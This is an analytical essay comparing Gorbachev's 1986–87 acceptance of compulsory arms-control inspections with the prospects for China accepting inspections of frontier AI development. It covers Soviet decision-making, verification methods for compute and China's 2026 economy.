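# Could China make a Gorbachev-style turn toward accepting AI inspections?

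## What would a Gorbachev-style turn on AI inspections be?

A Gorbachev-style turn on AI inspections would be a decision by China's top leadership to let foreign inspectors check its most advanced AI work, on terms that bound the United States equally and did not let China refuse individual inspections. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and by the end of 1987 his government had agreed to admit foreign inspectors to military exercises and missile plants, which earlier Soviet leaders had kept closed. The question arises for AI because the United States and China lead in building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and some researchers expect those models to become dangerous enough that rival governments will want to limit them together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working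 paper from the research institute RAND, that such limits would need checking because a state that held back could fall behind a rival that only claimed to.

### Verification and inspection

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets the standard for verification as greater confidence in compliance, usually gained by detecting violations, rather than certainty, which no treaty has offered.

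States do part of this work from outside, using satellites, sensors and other methods of watching a country without entering it, known as national technical means. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that governments have long used photographic satellites and electronic surveillance this way, and some treaties protect the practice. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found ten clauses that forbid interference with these means and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two states. Watching from outside works well for missile silos, which are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. It works less well for AI, because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what the chips inside are computing.

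In an on-site inspection, inspectors visit a place on another state's territory, and types of inspection differ in how much control the host keeps. For an invited visit, the host picks the day and the rooms, and can cancel. A routine inspection follows a schedule or quota set by treaty, usually at sites the host has declared. An inspection is compulsory when the host has agreed in advance not to refuse it. Many treaties make routine inspections compulsory, but the right to inspect matters most in a challenge inspection, in which a state that suspects a breach can have inspectors sent at short notice to a place the host did not offer. Inspections are reciprocal when each side may inspect the other on the same terms.

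The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which Washington and Moscow gave up a whole class of missiles, put compulsory and reciprocal inspection into practice. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched the trucks leaving its gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In the database, the parties themselves supplied the inspectors in 95% of bilateral cases, whereas treaties with many members far more often use a standing body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate. If a purely US–Chinese agreement on AI followed this pattern, American officials would inspect Chinese data centres, which would be harder for Beijing to accept than inspection by neutral civil servants.

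For decades, with some exceptions, Moscow refused foreign inspectors, seeing them as a cover for spying. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year in early 1963 to police a ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. In 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed that it could not refuse inspections of military exercises, and the INF Treaty followed a year later.

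### What AI inspectors would examine

Frontier AI depends on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, so most published schemes begin by finding the chips. In the simplest version, which Scher and Thiergart think governments could start at once, inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), written to help enforce the US export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips, classes such visits as established but invasive. It also describes inspection by video link, which is intrusive mainly during setup, and a newer check that needs no visitor. In this check, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. The weak point is the secret key that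 the chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Inspectors can count only the chips they know about. Developers can now spread one training run over several sites, so cheating would not require a single conspicuous building. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centres. They warn that even sites with around 5,000 chips might need monitoring.

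Once inspectors know where the chips are, they would turn to training records to find out what the chips are being used for. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for thirty days, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm that permitted jobs used 7 million of them, a hidden training run can have used at most the remaining 200,000, and the question is then whether that would have been enough. To confirm a job, a verifier reruns part of it and checks whether the result matches. Because this requires handling the code and data, Scher and Thiergart want it done in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they admit would be hard to achieve.

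They see more promise in a cruder method, in which inspectors would limit the connections between chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly within itself but only slowly with the outside world. Such a group could still answer users' questions, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run. The inspectors would need access to the machines but not to the code.

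An agreement might also require a model to pass safety tests before release. Inspectors would then need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists this among the claims worth verifying, along with the claim that training follows agreed code and data. Amodo builds verification tools, so it has an interest here. One proposed solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets to the other, but today's chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government.

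Even if inspectors could certify that a laboratory ran the agreed tests, they might still not know whether the model is safe. Arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* finds nothing comparable that would reveal a harmful AI system before it does harm. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their study, also calls measuring frontier models' abilities an unsolved problem.

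Inspectors could also interview engineers, and staff could report breaches through protected channels. Baker and colleagues rate both methods as simple and well precedented, but dependent on how loyal employees are and how well they lie. Interviews would matter most if an agreement limited research itself, because a better training method leaves no physical stock, such as chips, for inspectors to count. Inspectors could review documents too, including a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular use of a system is safe. The airline and oil industries already require safety cases.

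Satellites, whistleblowers and the timing of signals can provide evidence without foreign inspectors on site. Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, points to another possibility in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Cryptographic proofs could show an outside party that something happened without revealing anything about a model's data or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Counting chips, fitting cameras and limiting connections require people on site, and remote interviews are hard to trust if the host arranges them. Devices that tap the traffic between chips or measure the chips' power use could spare the host many later visits, but somebody has to install them, and both governments would have to vet them first.

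Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade chip-based and device-based methods until research has advanced a good deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. An agreement reached in the next few years would therefore rely on inspectors, and a state that refused them would be refusing most of the verification now possible. With better devices, China might accept a good deal of verification without admitting many inspectors.

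The published proposals use these methods to very different degrees. The most demanding is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human ability. It would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and the coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is above the proposed limit. Any cluster of more than 16 high-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The paper also proposes challenge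 inspections, and it acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

Daley describes a milder bargain. The United States and China would each declare any training run above a set size before it began, and neither would have to stop training. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not alter unnoticed. A jointly run secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and, as a fallback, could ask to inspect a site when something did not match. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also put remote monitoring first and visits second. They would have unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect is backed by a great power. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), the newest contribution, has Chinese and Western co-authors.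 It sorts the options into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and leaves open which ones both governments could accept.

### Four tests of a turn

Any of these schemes would need Beijing's consent, and consent comes in degrees. A decision counts as a turn if it passes four tests.

- It reverses a stated principle. The leadership accepts a kind of check that it had rejected as such, which is more than getting better terms for one it already allowed.
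- The top leadership makes it. In China that means Xi Jinping and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, or whoever succeeds them. A ministry or a company cannot do it for them.
- It is compulsory and reciprocal. China gives up the right to turn inspectors away, and Chinese inspectors gain the same rights in the United States.
- It overrides the objections of the security services. The people whose job is to guard secrets argue against it and lose.

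The last of these will be the hardest for outsiders to observe, since such arguments take place in private. The best evidence would be the list of sites open to inspection. As Daley points out, one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, and a scheme that exempted every cluster with a government customer would require the security services to give up little. Reciprocity does not depend on China alone. Even if Beijing offered everything, there would be no turn if Washington kept its own laboratories closed. Khrushchev's 1963 offer ended that way, and no treaty ever made it binding.

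Several smaller steps would fall well short of a Gorbachev-style turn. Two governments can use a hotline to explain an accident to each other, or exchange test methods to learn how the other examines its models. In a voluntary visit, the host chooses what the guests see. Audits by a country's own regulators do not count either. The European Union, the United States and China all have some form of these for AI, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which adds that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside checks. Diplomats call hotlines and exchanges confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Such steps can help in a crisis, but they are poor evidence that inspections are near. Moscow agreed to a hotline with Washington in 1963 and to rules for avoiding incidents at sea in 1972, but it did not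 accept inspectors it could not refuse until 1986.

The United States and China have no agreement on AI inspections. The AI dialogue and incident channel they announced in September 2026 have no means of verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding on human control of military AI in Shenzhen in November, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

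Explanations of the Soviet reversal usually cite four conditions: an economy strained by military spending and slow growth, a new generation of leaders, reformist advisers with influence over the leader, and a crisis of confidence in the Soviet system. Each has to be assessed separately for China in late 2026, starting with how much it contributed to the Soviet reversal.

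## Why did Moscow accept foreign inspectors in 1986 and 1987?

Moscow accepted foreign inspectors because Gorbachev wanted agreements that Western governments would not sign without inspection, and because he overruled the generals and security officials who objected. Economic weakness was one reason he wanted these agreements, but it does not explain why the change came in 1986. Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, and earlier leaders had still kept inspectors out.

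### Refusal, 1984–1985

The reversal took place at a conference in Stockholm, which opened in January 1984 with thirty-five countries (the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania). Its aim was to make a surprise attack in Europe harder to prepare. NATO wanted governments to announce large military exercises in advance, admit observers and allow inspections. The Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies preferred declarations, such as a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. According to Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, Moscow had come to Stockholm hoping to obstruct NATO's new missiles in Western Europe, and had wanted vague terms for the talks to avoid strict verification. At the opening, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, dismissed inspection as "an excuse to peek through the neighbor's fence", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets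 OK Limited On-Site Inspections*.

Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 did not change this position at first. *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* (Hotta 2021), which draws on newly available archives, finds that he wanted better relations with the West but had no concrete plan. Gromyko carried on as before. That summer Gorbachev replaced him with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had no diplomatic experience and so relied more on his colleagues. This gave the negotiators in Stockholm more freedom to shape policy.

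In September 1985 the American and Soviet ambassadors to the Stockholm conference agreed on an outline of the final document, which mentioned verification in general terms. Two months later Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan met in Geneva. In their joint statement they could report progress in only one arms negotiation, the Stockholm conference. The Soviet delegation in Stockholm still rejected on-site inspection.

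### How Gorbachev overruled the General Staff in 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000, with on-site inspection to confirm their destruction. The plan came from the military rather than his reformist advisers. Savranskaya and Blanton show in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff (the high command of the Soviet armed forces), had his own experts start work on it in 1985. The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda victory. If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces would count for more. But Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and according to his spokesman Andrei Grachev, he also saw that the generals would find it hard to oppose deep cuts after proposing them.

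For several months Soviet negotiators did little to act on the declaration. Hotta finds that Gorbachev announced one initiative after another while Soviet diplomacy kept largely to its old course. At Stockholm, Gorbachev had dropped a demand that the agreement cover naval exercises, but inspection remained blocked. After the spring sessions, the British ambassador told London that most diplomats put the chance of an agreement at 50% or less.

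Hotta argues that the Chernobyl accident was not the decisive impetus for Moscow's acceptance of inspection. The order of events fits this view. Gorbachev backed inspection at a Politburo meeting two months after the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but he had already endorsed it in January, and the General Staff went on opposing it after the accident. The government's slowness to admit the accident damaged Moscow's reputation abroad, and Chernobyl may have made secrecy harder to defend inside the Kremlin, but someone still had to overcome the opposition to inspection.

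That happened on 26 June 1986. Gorbachev invited Oleg Grinevsky, the head of the Soviet delegation in Stockholm, to the Politburo's discussion of the conference, which was highly unusual for an ambassador of his rank. Akhromeyev opposed on-site inspection, and Gorbachev sided with Grinevsky. Hotta attributes the Soviet decision to an alliance of Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and Grinevsky, which overcame the military and the KGB, the Soviet security service. Grinevsky's part may be overstated. He later co-wrote a memoir of the negotiations with an American counterpart, which Kosaka points to as a source on events inside the Kremlin, and negotiators' memoirs tend to exaggerate their own importance. In Hotta's account, the foreign ministry and the General Staff kept fighting after the June meeting, and Soviet negotiators had to improvise in the meantime.

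Grinevsky announced the change in Stockholm on 19 August. He said the Soviet Union could accept one or two compulsory inspections a year, and told reporters, "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them". He still refused to open every troop movement to inspection, and wanted to limit inspections to manoeuvres and transfers that governments had to announce.

At the end of August Moscow sent Akhromeyev to address the conference. No chief of the Soviet General Staff had visited a Western country before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*. He accepted inspection on three conditions: no more than two visits a year, Soviet aircraft to carry the inspectors, and no flights over restricted military areas. Akhromeyev had been the chief opponent, so his announcing the decision made it much harder for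 the armed forces to disown, but the conditions show that they were still trying to narrow it. With eleven days left, Moscow called Grinevsky and his General Staff adviser home for urgent consultations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks*.

### The terms of the Stockholm Document

The Stockholm conference, part of the wider East–West talks known as the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), ended on 22 September 1986. The *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allowed any participating state that doubted another's compliance to demand an inspection, which the other could not refuse. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request. A team had at most four members and 48 hours to finish its work.

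No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. The quota had been one of the last disputes. NATO had sixteen members and the Warsaw Pact seven, so NATO wanted to limit how many inspections each country could request, while Moscow wanted to limit how many each country had to receive. The agreement adopted Moscow's approach but set the limit at three rather than the one or two it had offered. The two sides also disagreed over who would supply the aircraft, because Soviet officials feared that Western planes would be used for spying. West German diplomats settled this with deliberately vague wording that let the inspecting and inspected states choose the aircraft by mutual agreement.

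Governments also had to announce exercises 42 days ahead if they involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. Moscow had proposed a threshold of 18,000 troops and NATO 6,000. These rules took effect at the start of 1987.

The accord was compulsory but had two important gaps. Inspectors could survey the area of an exercise, but the host could keep them out of military installations and other sensitive points. The inspection zone ran from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, which left out the United States and Canada. Soviet inspectors could therefore visit American troops in West Germany but not in Texas, while Western inspectors could enter the Soviet Union.

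Contemporaries disagreed about how much Moscow had given up. *Accord at Stockholm*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described an accord under which no state could mass forces without having to account for them promptly and admit inspectors. According to a 1986 Los Angeles Times commentary, the Soviet Union had improved its image while giving up very little security, since the military balance stayed the same. Both assessments are plausible. Moscow gave up a right of refusal that Soviet leaders had defended on principle for decades, but three short visits a year to troops in the field exposed few secrets. That limited exposure probably helped Gorbachev win the argument. Soviet officers were not alone in disliking the idea. Lundin notes that military establishments in several countries strongly resisted it.

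### From Reykjavik to the missile plants

On the day the Stockholm conference ended, Gorbachev met members of the Politburo to discuss a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik. According to *Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev 1986), by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, much of the talk concerned what Washington wanted first, which was the release of Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist, and a response to a list of dissidents. Gorbachev thought the summit would be very useful if they could make it happen. Early in October he justified concessions more bluntly to the officials preparing his position, telling them that the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race.

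Gorbachev and Chernyaev worked on the Soviet proposals themselves and, according to a Hoover Press history of the summit, were willing and able to override important institutional interests. But Gorbachev still needed the Politburo's approval. It endorsed his negotiating points in a resolution, and he probably could not go beyond that.

Reagan and Gorbachev nearly agreed to sweeping cuts at Reykjavik, but Gorbachev would not accept them unless the United States also limited its planned missile defence. In February 1987 another adviser, Alexander Yakovlev, urged him to drop that condition for intermediate-range missiles, which could reach targets up to 5,500 kilometres away. The Politburo agreed the next day.

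Within a year, Gorbachev had gone further than the Stockholm terms. By April he was offering the American secretary of state, George Shultz, a more intrusive inspection regime than Washington was prepared to accept. It is unclear which side first suggested inspections at any time and in any place. Savranskaya and Blanton credit a Soviet proposal of late March. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, implies that the Americans proposed them and were surprised when Moscow accepted.

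Gorbachev met stronger resistance over which missiles to destroy. The Soviet Oka missile had a tested range of 400 kilometres, below the treaty's lower limit of 500, but Shultz wanted it included. Gorbachev agreed on 14 April, before Marshal Akhromeyev had joined the meeting, and nobody told Akhromeyev. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". In May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and remove other senior officers who opposed the treaty. Officials threatened military negotiators with party discipline if they kept raising the Oka, and the military gave way about a week before the signing.

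Gorbachev accepted inspection at Stockholm before he removed these officers, so he did not need a purge to do it. The purge became necessary, or at least very useful, when he made concessions on a weapon the armed forces were proud of.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors from each side checked the other's declared numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. For thirteen years they could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first and ten times a year by the end. Some of the missiles were based in other countries, so both governments had to get those countries' consent to inspections.

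The treaty banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Votkinsk factory assembled. The two had a similar stage, and satellites could not reliably tell them apart. American inspectors therefore lived at Votkinsk, where they could examine what came out of the factory gate.

The final treaty let inspectors visit only declared sites, rather than any place at any time, and other missile factories stayed closed. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) lists inspections of suspect sites among the questions still open in the last stage of the talks. When Gorbachev proved willing to open nearly everything, American officials had to consider that Soviet inspectors could choose sites in the United States, and they settled for narrower inspections.

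### Was it economic decline or new ideas?

Scholars have argued for decades about why Gorbachev made these concessions. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000–01), the American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise material decline. They argue that the Soviet economy was slowing and cut off from the international production networks that enriched its rivals, so it could not sustain the country's military effort. This made retreat likely, and they think a different leader would have faced much the same pressure.

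Other scholars give more credit to ideas. Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* (2000) traces how Soviet intellectuals came to see their country as part of the Western world and how their thinking later reached the leadership. Jeffrey Checkel's *Ideas and International Political Change* (1997) looks at specialists in Soviet research institutes, who had a chance to promote their ideas when a new leader was looking for policies. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) stresses Soviet scientists' contacts with Western colleagues, through which arms-control proposals reached the Kremlin.

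There is good evidence that Soviet decline mattered. Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the economy, and Savranskaya and Blanton report that the more progressive military and political leaders widely agreed. Gorbachev's warning before Reykjavik is further evidence. Even Akhromeyev, who opposed inspection, had drafted a disarmament plan, so support for some kind of retreat extended well beyond the reformers.

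However, the economy was much the same in January 1984, when Gromyko ridiculed inspection, as in August 1986, when Grinevsky accepted it. When growth slowed under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union from 1964 to 1982, Moscow responded by deploying SS-20 missiles. His successor, Yuri Andropov, broke off the missile talks in 1983. Over the following year, Moscow began building more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year since deployment began, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Defenders of the material explanation can reasonably reply that pressure accumulates and that old leaders react late. But then decline can't explain why Moscow retreated in 1986 in particular.

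Economic decline also does not lead directly to inspections, because a government short of money can cut its forces without letting foreigners count what remains. The Stockholm accord saved Moscow almost no money because it removed no troops or tanks. The economic motive makes sense only if better relations with the West would eventually let Gorbachev spend less on defence, and if the West wanted inspections in return.

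The explanation based on ideas has a similar timing problem. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 which found that an advance across a Europe devastated by nuclear weapons would fail and most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Planners kept writing victory into their scenarios because Party doctrine required it. The finding had little effect on stated policy until a leader was willing to use it.

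Some of the arguments that moved the Politburo also had little to do with New Thinking, Gorbachev's doctrine that security had to be mutual, and could have come from a traditional Soviet diplomat. In a February 1987 memorandum that was mainly about American politics, Yakovlev argued that Moscow needed a quick agreement because Reagan was weak and had little time left. Shevardnadze worried about European opinion after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing.

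Ideas probably mattered mostly by making openness seem less dangerous. Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev had recognised there was no real risk in ending the arms race, because nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed. A leader who believes that has much less reason to hide his army's movements, and the KGB's warnings about spies worry him less. A leader with the same budget who expected an attack would have had good reason to keep the inspectors out.

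Gorbachev was still developing this view when he took office. Savranskaya and Blanton draw on the political scientist Janice Gross Stein, who found that he learned from Soviet experts, foreign officials and trial and error. Her account fits the fifteen months between his accession and the June meeting better than the idea that he arrived with a programme of reform.

Loss of faith in the Soviet system, often listed as a cause, fits the dates less well. Gorbachev was trying to revive the system in 1986. He turned to political reform at a Central Committee meeting in January 1987, four months after the Stockholm Document.

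### What Moscow got in return

Washington was asking for inspections, a fact that the dispute over Soviet motives can obscure. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012) calls the United States "almost invariably the demandeur" on verification, meaning the side that made the request. NATO had asked for inspections at Stockholm since 1984, and the US government said that no agreement was possible without them. Gorbachev could therefore get something in return for accepting inspections, which Soviet officials had always regarded as a loss.

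The Stockholm accord gave Gorbachev the first East–West arms agreement since 1979, shortly before he met Reagan in Reykjavik. Moscow also wanted a later conference on disarmament in Europe. An American delegate told the Los Angeles Times that this was the main Soviet objective for the next round of talks, and that Soviet officials knew they would not get it without success in Stockholm.

The INF Treaty brought Moscow a larger and more concrete gain by removing the American Pershing II missiles from West Germany. These could reach Soviet targets in less than fifteen minutes, and Moscow had no defence against them (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had "literally removed a pistol held to our head". The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but the ones it gave up could not reach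 the American mainland.

Gorbachev conceded more than some Western governments were asking for, so the bargain does not fully explain his decision. In June 1986 British officials were considering concessions on inspection, and West German officials were ready to replace it with better access for invited observers. In July the two countries' ambassadors gave the Soviet delegation a joint compromise that did not include on-site inspection. Moscow nevertheless accepted inspection publicly in August. The simplest explanation is that Gorbachev was negotiating mainly with Washington, which still insisted on inspection. His acceptance is also evidence that he wanted the agreement to succeed and was not trying to concede as little as possible.

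American officials tended to credit Western pressure. In its overview of the INF Treaty, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency named US persistence and allied solidarity as the main reasons for the agreement, though it was writing for senators who were about to vote on the treaty and had an interest in saying so. The pressure did have an effect. In November 1984, before Gorbachev took over, Moscow agreed to resume the talks it had abandoned when NATO's missiles arrived, but it did not accept inspectors then. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Reagan's belligerence had backfired and made Soviet leaders more stubborn. Western pressure made a deal more valuable to Moscow, but it took a leader who wanted a deal to accept inspections in return.

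### How much each condition mattered

One case cannot prove that a condition was necessary, so the weights below are judgments from the sequence of events.

| Condition | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leader willing to overrule the military and security services | Necessary, not sufficient | Akhromeyev and the KGB would otherwise have prevailed, but Gorbachev governed for fifteen months before he overruled them. |
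| A rival that asked for inspections and offered something in return | Necessary, not sufficient | Without the demand there was nothing to trade, but Washington had made similar demands for decades. |
| Reform-minded officials with access to the leader | Probably necessary | Shevardnadze and Grinevsky gave Gorbachev a workable alternative to the General Staff's position. |
| Economic strain | Helpful, perhaps necessary as a motive | It made an end to the arms race attractive, but under Brezhnev it produced no such change. |
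| A limited first step | Helpful | Stockholm exposed few secrets and set a precedent for the INF Treaty. |
| A crisis of confidence in the system | At most helpful | Gorbachev accepted inspectors before he turned to political reform. |
| A shock such as Chernobyl | At most helpful | The accident did not end the General Staff's opposition. |

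## Is China under the economic strain that pressed on Gorbachev?

China's economic strain only partly resembles what Gorbachev faced. Its growth is slowing, its property market is in a long slump and many of its local governments are short of money. But its armed forces take a much smaller share of output than Soviet forces did, and its planners expect AI to help restore growth. Limiting AI might therefore make the strain on Xi's government worse, whereas Gorbachev could hope to ease his by ending an arms race. Chips are the main exception, because US export controls hold back China's AI companies and Beijing might accept some inspection to get the controls lifted.

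### The Soviet economy in the 1980s

Soviet statistics were unreliable, so any comparison relies on disputed figures. The official figures put growth above 3% a year in 1981–85. The CIA, which kept its own accounts of the Soviet economy, estimated about 2%. Grigory Khanin, a Soviet economist who corrected the official data for hidden price rises, estimated about 0.6%. All three sets of figures show that growth had slowed since the 1960s.

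Economists disagreed even more about how much of Soviet output went to the military. In the mid-1980s Moscow published a defence budget of around 20 billion roubles, which few people in the West believed. In 1989 Gorbachev gave a figure of 77 billion, a little over 8% of output. CIA analysts had counted the weapons, estimated what each would cost to make, and concluded that the military took 15–17% of output. Some critics thought the true share was above 20%, because they believed the CIA had overestimated the size of the economy. Soviet planners set prices by decree, so nobody could measure exactly what the military cost the economy.

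The Soviet Union also depended on energy exports. Oil and gas brought in more than half of the hard currency it used to buy Western grain and machinery, and the world oil price fell by about half in 1986. That fall was the economic pressure closest in time to Gorbachev's decision to accept inspectors that June, though he had already endorsed inspection in January, when the price had only just begun to drop. Moscow owed Western lenders roughly $30 billion, a small sum for such a large economy, but it had to repay them in currencies it earned mostly by selling oil.

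### China's economy in 2026

China's economy grew by 4.6% in the first nine months of 2026, according to official data (中国网, *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%*, 2026). That is near the bottom of the government's target range of 4.5–5% (The Free Press Journal, *China GDP Growth Beats Estimates At 4.5% In Jul-Sep Quarter*, 2026). In its annual review of China, the IMF (2026) projects that growth will fall steadily to 3.4% in 2030. Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, put growth in 2024 at 2.4–2.8%, about half the official rate. If Rhodium is right, China's growth is not far above the CIA's estimate for the Soviet Union in the early 1980s.

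Property is the weakest part of the economy. Property investment fell 20.6% in the first nine months of 2026, and sales of new homes fell 13.9% in value. Total fixed investment, which also covers factories and infrastructure, fell 7.2%.

Falling prices have been the usual sign of weak demand in China, but prices are now rising. Consumer prices did not rise in 2025, but they were 0.9% higher in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier. Factory prices rose by 5% in the year to September, probably more because of higher costs than recovering demand. The prices that factories paid for their inputs rose faster, by 6.9%, after months of tension around the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up the price of oil. In mid-October, an IMF official still described the economy as "teetering on deflation", according to The Straits Times' *IMF urges China to deploy bigger fiscal stimulus*.

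Local governments carry much of the debt. Many borrowed through companies they set up to pay for roads, housing and industrial parks, which kept the loans off their own budgets. The IMF includes this borrowing in what it calls augmented debt, which stood at 126.6% of output in 2025. It expects that figure to exceed 150% by 2030. AMRO (2026), a body that monitors East Asian economies, finds that repayments on this hidden debt and weak revenue have left lower-level governments little room to support growth.

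Many households are under strain as well. Unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 reached 18.9% in August 2025, more than three times the overall urban rate. The population has shrunk every year since 2022, falling by more than three million in 2025.

China's external finances are much stronger than the Soviet Union's were. Its exports grew by 16.4% in the first nine months of 2026. The IMF expects a current-account surplus (roughly, what a country earns abroad minus what it spends there) of 4% of output this year, according to ABC Color's *El FMI rebaja una décima, hasta el 4,5 %, su previsión* (2026). China also holds about $3.7 trillion in official reserves. Because it imports oil, a collapse in oil prices like the one in 1986 would help it.

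The two countries differ most in their defence burden. China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, or 1.3% of output. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which adds military spending that the budget leaves out, estimated 1.7% for 2024. Even double SIPRI's estimate would be about a fifth of the CIA's figure for the Soviet Union.

| Measure | Soviet Union | China |
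|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | About 2% in 1981–85 (CIA); above 3% (official); 0.6% (Khanin) | 5.0% in 2025 and 4.6% in January–September 2026 (official); 2.4–2.8% in 2024 (Rhodium) |
| Defence, share of output | 15–17% in the mid-1980s (CIA); just over 8% in 1989 (Gorbachev) | 1.3% in 2025 (official); 1.7% in 2024 (SIPRI) |
| Oil | Oil and gas earned over half of hard currency in the early 1980s (Western estimates) | Importer; crude imports fell 23% in March–June 2026 from a year earlier (IMF, in ABC Color) |
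| Debt | About $30 billion owed to Western lenders in the mid-1980s (Western estimates) | Augmented debt of 126.6% of output in 2025 (IMF), mostly owed at home |
| Foreign technology | Western embargo on strategic goods, coordinated through a committee called CoCom | US controls on advanced chips since October 2022, extended to rented chips in November 2026 |

The two debt figures measure different things. Soviet leaders knew that their foreign creditors could refuse to lend again. Beijing owes most of its debt to Chinese banks and savers, over whom it has a great deal of control, so the debt can slow growth for years without forcing the government to seek foreign help.

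### Why a weak economy may make Beijing want more AI

Soviet weapons plants competed with the rest of industry for engineers, machine tools and good materials. Gorbachev's first economic programme depended on re-equipping civilian factories, so the arms race hindered it. An arms agreement could free some of these resources, which made it easier to accept the inspections that Washington required before it would sign.

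China's plans give AI the opposite role. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI Plus", a programme that aims to bring AI into industry, science, public services and consumer goods. The guidelines set targets for adoption of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 continues the programme. It also makes a national computing network, which would link data centres across the country, one of six priority networks (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*).

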